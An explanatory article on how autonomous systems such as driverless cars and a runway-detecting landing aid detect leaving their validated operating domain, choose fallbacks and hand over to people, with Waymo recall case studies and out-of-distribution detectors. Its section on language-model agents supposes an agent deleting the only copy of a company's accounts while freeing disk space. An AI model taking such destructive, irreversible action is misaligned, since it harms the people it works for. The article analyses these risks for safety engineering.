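# Detecting at run time that a system has left its validated domain, and choosing what it does next

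## What it means for a system to leave its validated domain

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and automatic landing aids, act with little or no human supervision. The *validated domain* of such a system is the set of conditions under which its developers have tested it and judged it acceptably safe. The test results are weak evidence of how the system will behave outside that domain, and a system in long use will probably leave it at some point, for example when fog comes in or a road crew moves the lanes. Engineers in aviation, driving and robotics have therefore worked on how a running system can detect that it has left its validated domain and what it should do next.

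A runway detector shows both problems on a small scale. Airliners may one day fly with a single pilot, who could be too busy during landing to do everything two pilots do now. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe a landing system that would take over part of the work. A camera photographs the ground ahead, a neural network finds the runway in the image, and the system computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network for this task and set out the conditions for its use. The runway must have distinctive painted markings, and nothing may hide any part of it. The aircraft must be at most three nautical miles away, between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees above the runway and no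 more than 4 degrees to either side, and it must not also be lined up with another runway. It must be clear daylight, without fog or rain.

Suppose that fog now drifts across the approach. The system has then left its domain as the written conditions define it. The foggy image may still resemble the images that the network learned from. Even if it doesn't, the network may still find the runway.

### Three boundaries

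The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written list of conditions under which designers intend a system to work, such as road type, speed and weather. The term comes from driving, where the engineering association SAE International publishes the standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency later adapted the idea for aircraft. An ODD records a design decision, and the reasons for it can be mundane. The runway detector's ODD excludes some conditions because the available data could not show them. The training images came from Google Earth, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which extends the same image collection, notes that virtual globes cannot simulate clouds or changing weather. The first version of the collection also left out airports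 with several runways, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is unlike the data that developers trained the model on. The term treats the training images as a sample from a wider population of similar images, the training distribution, and images outside that population are OOD. The boundary is blurry. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, took a network that classifies small photographs and brightened its test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent. Those figures don't show at which step the images became OOD, so anyone who builds a test for OOD inputs has to choose one.

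*Model scope* is the set of inputs on which a given model is in fact correct enough, whether or not they resemble its training data. Guérin and colleagues give the strict version: if f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope of f is every x for which f(x) = Ω(x). How much error still counts as correct depends on the task. For the runway, Dario and colleagues accepted a detection only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together. Model scope belongs to one particular model, so a second network trained on the same images will probably have a different one. Nobody can map it completely, since that would take the true answer for every possible input. On a labelled test set, however, checking whether an input fell inside it is simple, which cannot be said of the training distribution.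 (The similar phrase "out-of-model-scope" has another meaning in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). There it describes an input for which the network's internal features lack the content that its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.)

Model scope is the boundary that matters for safety. The ODD and the training distribution are substitutes that engineers can obtain more easily, but both can mislead.

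A model can fail on a familiar input. Guérin and colleagues show an unaltered test photograph of a frog that the network labelled a ship. A check that detects only unfamiliar inputs would miss this error. A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input, as when the same network correctly labelled a cat at the strongest brightness setting, where it got most images wrong. Fog had a milder effect on the runway detector. Dario and colleagues found errors on about 20 per cent of ordinary test images and 29 per cent of images with the thickest simulated fog, so the network was still right about most of the images that its ODD excludes.

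Some conditions fall inside the ODD but barely appear in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, and the designers made no claims about it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it if it appears in only a few training images. The model may also miss a sign that the data do cover, if the training settings that gave the best overall score left that sign unlearned. The runway detector has a gap like the one for rare signs, because its developers trained it on images of 22 runways, while the ODD includes any runway with clear markings.

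Dario and colleagues sort these cases into *ODD violations*, *OOD threats* (a term they reserve for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD) and *in-distribution errors*. They draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already written. Their own data did not follow this convention at first. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, showed the runway from a position and angle that the ODD allowed, and they discarded the rest before training.

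### Four steps, and how each can fail

Handling an exit from the validated domain requires specifying the domain, detecting the exit, choosing a fallback, and involving a person where needed.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a specification with only three statements: the system drives only on motorways, pedestrians are prohibited there, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Each statement fixes an acceptable value for one attribute of the surroundings. A finite list like this has to represent a set of situations that may be infinite, so somebody has to decide which attributes to include. Some standards might include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while others would omit it as too fine a detail. If an omitted attribute turns out to matter, the system can be in danger even though every statement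 in its specification holds. Shakeri also criticizes J3016 for defining the ODD through "operating conditions" without defining that term, so two engineering teams can read the same sentence differently.

A *monitor* is a component that watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm when it detects that the system has left its validated domain. It can only use the signals it receives. Dario and colleagues built a monitor to enforce the runway detector's ODD by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted ranges. It could not detect fog, which the ODD explicitly prohibited, because their image records contained no information about weather.

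Even a monitor with good signals makes two kinds of error. *Residual hazard* is the share of all cases in which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. *Availability cost* is the share of all cases in which the model is right and the monitor rejects its output. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and its monitor rejects 12 of those 20 and 15 of the 80 it got right. The monitor has accepted 8 wrong outputs, so the residual hazard is 0.08 and the availability cost is 0.15. Both are fractions of the same 100 images, which makes them easy to compare.

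Nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore concludes that developers can measure how often an advanced detector raises false alarms, and can rank detectors on chosen datasets, but cannot measure in advance what share of real exits a detector will catch. For a simple check, they can estimate a minimum share. If half of all exits consist of a car leaving Germany, and a location check catches 99 per cent of those, the check alone catches at least 49.5 per cent of exits, though the one-half is itself an estimate made at design time.

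A monitor must detect a violation of the ODD and also estimate how long it will last. SAE International's J3016 describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the car can continue by using its map or following the vehicle ahead, and under J3016 this is not necessarily an exit from the ODD. If the lines stay faded for longer, the system prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

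A system's *fallback* is what it does after an alarm in place of its normal behaviour. It might continue at lower speed, switch to a simpler controller, stop, or hand over to a person. For road vehicles, the fallback usually ends in a *minimal risk condition* (MRC), a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle there is a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM). These terms are still changing. *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, listed on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

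A fallback can fail because the system was never able to carry it out. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions and warns that a system capable of one may be incapable of the other. A car may be able to pull over by itself on a road with a clear shoulder but have no equally good option on a road without one. A fallback can also come too late. A *safety envelope* is a set of states in which a known safe action remains available, and an alarm is most useful while the system is still inside it. Stopping is also not always possible. An aircraft on approach cannot stop in the air, so a fallback for the runway detector has to be some other way of flying.

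The last step is a *handover*, the transfer of control or of a decision from the system to a person. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance gives advice or confirmation without driving the vehicle. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. This works because the car has already stopped and can wait. A person who receives a handover at motorway speed may have only seconds to understand the situation, and may have been paying attention to something else.

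### Who must respond when the domain ends

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how the design divides the work between person and machine. Levels 2, 3 and 4 all have limited ODDs but differ in who has to deal with the limit.

| Level | Who must notice that the domain is ending | Who must respond | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who supervises throughout | The driver | J3016 requires no fallback from the system, though some cars brake to a stop |
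| 3 | The system, which issues a request to intervene | The person in the driver's seat, or a remote user | The vehicle may stop in its lane as a last resort |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

The system's duties change most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road, and the driver must watch for the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the system must detect the limits of its own operational design domain (ODD). At Level 3, it must also keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, so that the person has time to respond.

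The larger change for the person comes at Level 4. When a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway, it may alert the passenger to resume driving. If the passenger is asleep, the car performs the fallback itself.

These levels describe the roles that designers have assigned, and SAE International states that actual performance may differ. A driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Likewise, a Level 4 classification means that the designers assigned the fallback to the system, but it isn't evidence that the fallback works well.

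### Language model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It might search a company's files, run a program on what it finds and email the result to a customer. An agent can leave its validated domain just as a car can, but all three boundaries are harder to draw for an agent.

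Shakeri's motorway system needed three attributes, each with a value that a sensor or a map could supply. An agent's input is whatever text its users, web pages and tools provide, and nobody has a comparably short list of attributes that separates the tasks it does well from those it does badly. Developers could treat the list of tools it may use as a boundary, but an agent can misuse a permitted tool. The difficulty of specifying a domain predates agents. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. The difficulty is greater for agents, because with the runway detector engineers could at least write down the aircraft's position and the weather.

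Similarity to the training data is a poor guide for a model trained on text about most subjects that people write about. Model scope still makes sense in principle, but it becomes hard to check when the correctness of one step depends on facts discovered later. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete an old folder with an ordinary command that it has permission to use, and the folder turns out to have held the only copy of last year's accounts.

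The agent could have asked before acting. *Abstention* is an agent's explicit decision not to take an action, by refusing, asking or handing over, and is its closest equivalent to the car's request to intervene. But without a separate monitor, the model that decides whether to abstain is the same model whose competence is in doubt. The runway system's position check can instead use satellite navigation and motion sensors, whose readings do not depend on how the network interprets the image.

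## Writing the boundary down and watching it

To enforce an ODD at run time, engineers have to turn each written condition into a comparison between a measurement and a limit. For road vehicles, two standards supply a starting list of conditions. *PAS 1883* (2020), from the British Standards Institution, sorts them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and *ISO 34503* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization, keeps the same groups. Scenery includes the type of road, its lanes and junctions, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the vehicle's own motion and the other traffic, including special vehicles such as police cars. A monitor also has to track the health of the vehicle's equipment, which fits less neatly into these groups, because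 a dirty camera can make driving as unsafe as fog does.

A motorway system might run checks like these, with purely illustrative limits:

| Attribute | Signal | Limit | Weakness of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Satellite position, matched to a map | Motorway, with the lane open | The map may be older than the roadworks |
| Weather | Visibility estimate from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) | At least 143 m at a speed of 30 m/s | The estimate is rough when the road ahead is empty |
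| Light | Camera exposure, and the sun's position from the clock | Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon | A tunnel changes the light at once |
| Traffic | Objects that the perception software reports | No pedestrians on the carriageway | The monitor inherits every object that the software misses |
| Connectivity | Delay of test messages to a control centre | Reply within 1 s | Coverage can end without warning |
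| Vehicle health | Self-tests, and comparison between sensors | All forward sensors agree | Dirt can shorten a sensor's range without causing an electrical fault |

The vehicle is inside its ODD only if every check passes. Sometimes a check has no reading, as with fog in the runway detector's monitor. A safer design lets each check return pass, fail or unknown, and treats unknown as a fail. Designers must also decide how to handle conditions that nobody listed. A permissive specification allows them, while a restrictive one forbids them. The restrictive kind is safer in principle, but a monitor cannot reject an unlisted condition that does not show up in any of its signals.

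The checks are least trustworthy where the monitor relies on the same software that drives the car. For example, the monitor and the driving system may both depend entirely on the cameras and the software that recognises cones to determine whether the lane ahead is open. If that software misses the cones, both will treat the lane as open.

### How much notice a limit needs

An alarm that sounds exactly at the limit comes too late, because every fallback takes time. Take a car that enters fog at v = 30 m/s (108 km/h). It should always be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the system takes t = 1 s to react and then brakes at a = 4 m/s², the stopping distance is

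d = vt + v²/(2a) = 30 + 900/8 = 142.5 m.

At this speed, the ODD ends when visibility drops below 142.5 m. Suppose visibility is falling by 10 m every second, and an orderly exit, such as a handover to the person in the driver's seat, needs 10 s of notice. Visibility will fall by another 100 m in that time, so the alarm must sound at 242.5 m. In general, the alarm level is d + rT, where r is the rate at which visibility falls and T is the notice the exit needs.

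The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the visibility sensor can read up to 10 per cent too high, the alarm has to sound at a reading of 267 m, because the true visibility may be only 243 m. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 255 m and the alarm level to 355 m. A monitor that tracks visibility but ignores the road surface would not sound its alarm until visibility had fallen more than 110 m below that level.

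Speed matters even more, and the system controls it. At 20 m/s the car from the first calculation can stop in 70 m. If it slows gently to that speed during its 10 s of notice, it will then have 142.5 m of visibility, about twice what it needs. If the fog kept thickening at the same rate, the car would reach its new limit 7 s later. Slowing down can thus keep a car inside its domain for a while, or indefinitely if the fog stops thickening.

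A wider margin causes more unnecessary alarms. Some fog banks reduce visibility to 240 m and then clear, and each of them now sets off an alarm even though the car never came near its limit.

The calculation also assumes that the condition worsens gradually, but some conditions, such as a row of cones, begin abruptly. A ten-second handover at 30 m/s takes 300 m of road, so if the car's cameras recognise cones only from 150 m, the car gets 5 s of notice. That is just enough distance to stop, but not enough time for the handover. Notice of abrupt conditions has to come from something with a longer range than the sensors, such as a map that includes planned roadworks.

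### Fixed rules, run-time restriction and learned monitors

The checks in the table are fixed rules. Engineers can read them, test them one at a time, and tell from any alarm which attribute caused it. Their main weakness is that they usually treat attributes separately. Suppose a car has driven safely at 30 m/s in clear air and at 20 m/s with 70 m of visibility. A designer who writes down the extremes will allow speeds up to 30 m/s and visibility of at least 70 m. A car doing 30 m/s with 70 m of visibility meets both limits but needs twice that distance to stop. The stopping-distance formula supplies a joint rule that excludes this case, but nobody has such a formula for a low sun on a wet road with worn lane markings.

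Fixed rules are also written for a vehicle in full working order. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the vehicle keep a representation of its ODD in software and shrink it when part of the system degrades. The method identifies what the vehicle can no longer do, removes the conditions that require the lost ability, then checks whether the vehicle's current situation is still within the reduced ODD. If so, the vehicle can continue; otherwise, it needs a fallback.

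For example, suppose dirt cuts a forward sensor's range from 250 m to 100 m. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car doing 24 m/s (86 km/h) can stop in 96 m, so the restricted domain has a speed limit of about 24 m/s. The restricted domain lets the car continue in the slow lane, and perhaps leave at the next exit, whereas a system with a fixed ODD would have to either ignore the fault or stop altogether.

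This flexibility requires someone to work out beforehand which conditions each fault or combination of faults rules out. Ten components that each either work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations. The vehicle also has to detect the fault, because it won't narrow its domain if the dirty sensor still passes its self-test.

In April 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, manually restricted the domain of its whole fleet. An empty Waymo car had come to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The failure was in the car's response rather than its monitoring. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and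 map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road was likely to flood. Colwell and colleagues' method restricts the domain when one vehicle loses an ability, whereas Waymo restricted it because every vehicle turned out to lack one.

Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML Models*, learn the boundary instead of writing it down. They define an ODD as the conditions under which using a learned component does not endanger the system, which is closer to model scope than to a designer's list. Their method does not need access to the component's internals. It runs the system in simulation and records whether the system stayed safe, along with the kind of observations a monitor could make in operation. A learning algorithm then fits a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of recent observations, whether the system is about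 to leave its ODD. The method then tests the monitor for cases it gets wrong and uses them to refine it.

Because such a monitor uses a sequence, it can in principle learn that visibility of 240 m and falling is more dangerous than a steady 200 m, without anyone supplying the formula. It can also learn joint limits, such as how speed and visibility limit each other. But it learns only from what the simulator can produce, so if the simulated roads contain no police roadblocks, the search for errors will not find those that occur at roadblocks.

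Developers can also fit a boundary to records of real operation, accepting combinations of conditions close to those in which the system has performed acceptably. This avoids relying on an artificial simulator and excludes the untested combination of high speed and thick fog. However, companies mostly operate their vehicles where they expect them to do well, so the records contain few failures. Developers therefore can't tell from the records whether conditions missing from them are dangerous or just untested.

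Fixed rules are probably the best choice wherever a condition has a reliable signal and a limit that engineers can justify, because anyone can inspect them afterwards. Run-time restriction builds on such rules and pays off most in vehicles that cannot easily stop for every fault. A learned monitor is most useful for combinations that nobody knows how to write down, though its alarms are harder to explain and its measured error rates hold only for conditions like those in its data. All of these methods depend on signals that register the relevant condition. (Statistical detectors for unfamiliar inputs relax this requirement a little, since they examine the raw input without first naming an attribute.)

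### Closed lanes and hand signals

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two safety recalls, one over cars that drove in closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the company's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. PAS 1883 includes roadworks and police vehicles in its taxonomy, so a designer who worked through the standard would have come across both conditions.

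The trouble with closed lanes had begun in the spring, with six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed freeway lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for an earlier recall of 3,871 vehicles, gives different causes for the two groups. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the signs. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing does not specify which of these causes applied to each of the seven cars.

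Waymo's remedy covered both detection and response. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

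Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the sequence of events from the new recall notice. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places those three on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

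According to the available account, the November recall involved failures of both detection and response. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but linking to the federal recall report. The article does not separate the eleven incidents by cause, so nobody outside the company can tell how many cars failed to detect the closure and how many detected it and drove in anyway.

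The two failures need different fixes. A car that misses the cones needs better recognition, or a source of information other than its cameras. A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid something else needs different priorities. The May incidents suggest that the software weighed a closed lane against other hazards, where a strict ODD limit would have ruled the lane out. But a strict limit can also be dangerous, because entering a closed lane is occasionally the only way to avoid a crash.

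The police incident is harder to express as a limit. In a traffic break, which Hogan describes from experience in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, usually so that somebody can remove debris or deal with an accident ahead. The day after the Burlingame incursions, a Waymo car tried to pass such a break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The car was steering around the patrol cars, so it had presumably detected them as vehicles, but it seems not to have recognized that their weaving meant no one could pass for the next few minutes. A check for "police vehicle present" would have returned the right value without supplying that rule. Hogan found a first traffic break confusing but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

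Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car at the intersection followed an officer's directions, that something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and that a collision followed. The report does not explain what the software did in between. Plausibly, it stopped treating the officer as in charge when the officer disappeared from view. A monitor that recomputes every attribute from the latest sensor readings is prone to this error because it cannot distinguish an officer who has left from one hidden behind a lorry. The monitor would need to keep a record that a person had taken charge of the intersection until it had evidence that normal signals applied again. Waymo finished its software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

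Waymo had no remedy for the closed lanes by the end of the month, and the California DMV had already intervened. The state approves the ODD in which Waymo may carry passengers, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state agreed to an expanded one on 21 November 2025. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company from operating or testing its vehicles on the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, having offered it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

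The ban and the April flood restrictions work in the same way. The cars could not reliably handle a condition such as a closed lane or deep water, so Waymo or its regulator substituted a cruder condition that was easy to check. A map shows whether a road is a freeway, and a forecast shows where flooding is likely. The substitutes are more dependable, but the ban also excludes every freeway trip on which all the lanes are open. It also leaves some cases unsettled, and Hogan asks what should happen if police direct a car onto a detour that leads to a highway where it is not allowed to go.

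## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely model errors

Statistical detectors score how unusual an input is, using the input itself or the network's response to it instead of a written list of attributes. They raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most of them need only the model's training data and no examples of failure.

In a network that sorts photographs into classes, the last layer produces one number for each class, called a *logit*, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The second-to-last layer produces a longer list of numbers, called *features*, which summarise the image.

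### Scoring an input

The simplest score uses only the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of the class probabilities a classifier outputs, and a low value triggers an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still includes it among the 22 earlier detectors it compares.

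Softmax ignores the overall size of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every pᵢ unchanged. The *energy score*, which dates from 2020, keeps that information:

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (10, 0, 0) for one image and (2, −8, −8) for another. The top logit leads the others by 10 in both cases, so the softmax confidence is the same, 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9999. The energy scores are about 10 and 2. If familiar images usually score above 5, a monitor that uses energy will reject the second image, while one that uses softmax will accept both.

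The energy score can also miss likely errors. The logits (10, 10, 10) give a score of 11.1, higher than for either image above, although the network has no basis for choosing between the three classes. The softmax confidence, at 0.33, does show the problem.

Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, developers run the training images through the network and compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new image with features h then gets the score

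M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent feature has a standard deviation of 5, a difference of 3 adds 9 to the score in the first feature but only 0.36 in the second. The method works best if each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. *Nearest-neighbour distance* does not need that assumption. It stores the features of all the training images and measures the distance from h to the k-th closest of them (k might be 50).

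A third approach trains an additional network. An *autoencoder* compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. It learns to do this on the training images, so the *reconstruction error* ‖x − x̂‖² should be larger for unfamiliar ones. However, some autoencoders also have low error on simple unfamiliar images, such as a photograph of a blank wall. *Random network distillation* trains a network f on familiar data to reproduce the output of a second network g, whose random weights never change. Because f was not trained to match g on other inputs, the gap ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

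Finally, developers can train several networks for the same task from different random starting points and measure their disagreement. If network m gives the class probabilities pₘ, and p̄ is the average over M networks, one measure is

D(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖pₘ − p̄‖².

Suppose two networks give an image's two possible classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and their disagreement D is 0.32. If both networks gave (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but D would be 0. Disagreement therefore helps to distinguish an image whose class the training data left undetermined from one that is inherently ambiguous.

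| Detector | What developers must prepare | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Nothing beyond the classifier | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and one covariance matrix | A small matrix calculation |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored features, about 100 MB for 50,000 images with 512 features each | A search through the stored features |
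| Reconstruction error | A trained autoencoder | One pass through the autoencoder |
| Random network distillation | A random network and a trained imitator | One pass through each, often small |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained copies of the model | One pass through every copy |

Hodge and colleagues call a detector a *filter* if it forms part of the model and a *wrapper* if it is a separate algorithm around the model. Filters add little computation, but they share the model's weaknesses. If a network maps a cyclist and a signpost to the same features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

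### What image benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test a detector on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The *AUROC* is the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the detector scores the familiar image as more familiar, so guessing achieves 50 per cent. *FPR95*, as *AOE* (2026) defines it, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

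The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, divides collections of unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, and far ones (Genç et al., *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026). Near collections are much harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar set, the detector's AUROC was 96.7 per cent on Textures, a far collection, and 84.2 per cent on NINCO, a near one. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 60.9 per cent, so a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images would also have accepted about three in five of the unfamiliar ones. When the familiar set was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the detector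 separated it perfectly from handwritten digits, but this is an easy distinction that a car is unlikely to need to make.

Sources differ on which datasets they label "near" and "far". The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as near to ImageNet. *AOE* follows OpenOOD and lists iNaturalist as far from a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

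These results also come from classifiers, whereas the runway detector has to draw a box around an object. Dario and colleagues found that very few detectors of unfamiliar inputs had been designed for that task.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector with a perfect score on these benchmarks would still miss many errors. Guérin and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an imaginary detector that rejected every image from the unfamiliar collection and accepted every image from the familiar one. They paired each of three familiar collections with nine unfamiliar ones and used two types of network, which made 54 scenarios. Of the nine unfamiliar collections, three contained new classes, three contained altered images, such as blurred ones, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

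In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, was below 0.93. The errors it failed to reject were all on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

How much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs helps depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of 900 familiar images and 60 per cent of 100 unfamiliar ones. It makes 45 + 60 = 105 errors, and the detector catches 60 of them, or 57 per cent. The 45 errors it misses give a residual hazard of 0.045 per image, and the 40 unfamiliar images it rejects that the network had classified correctly give a loss of availability of 0.04. If only 10 of the unfamiliar images turn up, the detector catches 6 errors out of 51, or 12 per cent. A system that sees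 mostly familiar inputs may therefore make most of its errors on them, and a novelty detector can't catch those errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, and found that the ranking depended on whether they were judged on detecting unfamiliar images or model errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training images' features and rejects images whose features fall outside the boxes, had the highest recall for model errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual benchmark, which tests for unfamiliar images, could therefore have passed over the monitor that caught the most errors. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detectors in which many could not separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Failing to separate them lowers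 a detector's score on a novelty benchmark, but a safety monitor should reject both.

The same detectors can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs or likely model errors, and the critique mostly concerns how to evaluate and fit them. For example, one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that treats those images as normal learns a boundary that is too wide. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting the Outside-the-Box monitor, its average recall rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision and no added computation at run time.

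Novelty still warrants caution. If an image shows a class for which the network has no label, the network's answer must be wrong, and Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a detector loses nothing by rejecting the image. The framework for the runway detector, which three of them later worked on with Dario, keeps OOD monitoring alongside ODD checks and monitoring for model errors. A monitor for model errors has the same limit as a learned ODD monitor, because its test results may not hold for images unlike those in the test set. Even if the network is right about such an image, testing would not have given grounds to expect it.

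Developers should choose between monitors based on the model errors they catch on test sets that include unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliarity alone probably justifies a mild response, such as slowing down, more often than a drastic one, such as stopping on a motorway.

### When detection is learnable

Better detectors may narrow the gap on near collections, but what any detector can learn from familiar data alone is limited. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this limit mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Roughly, they call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only familiar examples approaches the lowest error its class of models allows as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

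Sometimes no amount of training data can reveal which inputs to reject as unfamiliar. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in operation are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts only inputs from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule rejects that strip. This wrongly rejects a tenth of the familiar inputs, or 5 per cent of the total, but accepting the strip would let through all the unfamiliar ones, which are 50 per cent of the total. The training data look the same in both cases, so they cannot show which rule to use.

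Overlap of this kind makes detection unlearnable in the most general setting. The longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that removing the overlap is not always enough. For fully connected networks, a standard type, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so no training set will come close to covering them.

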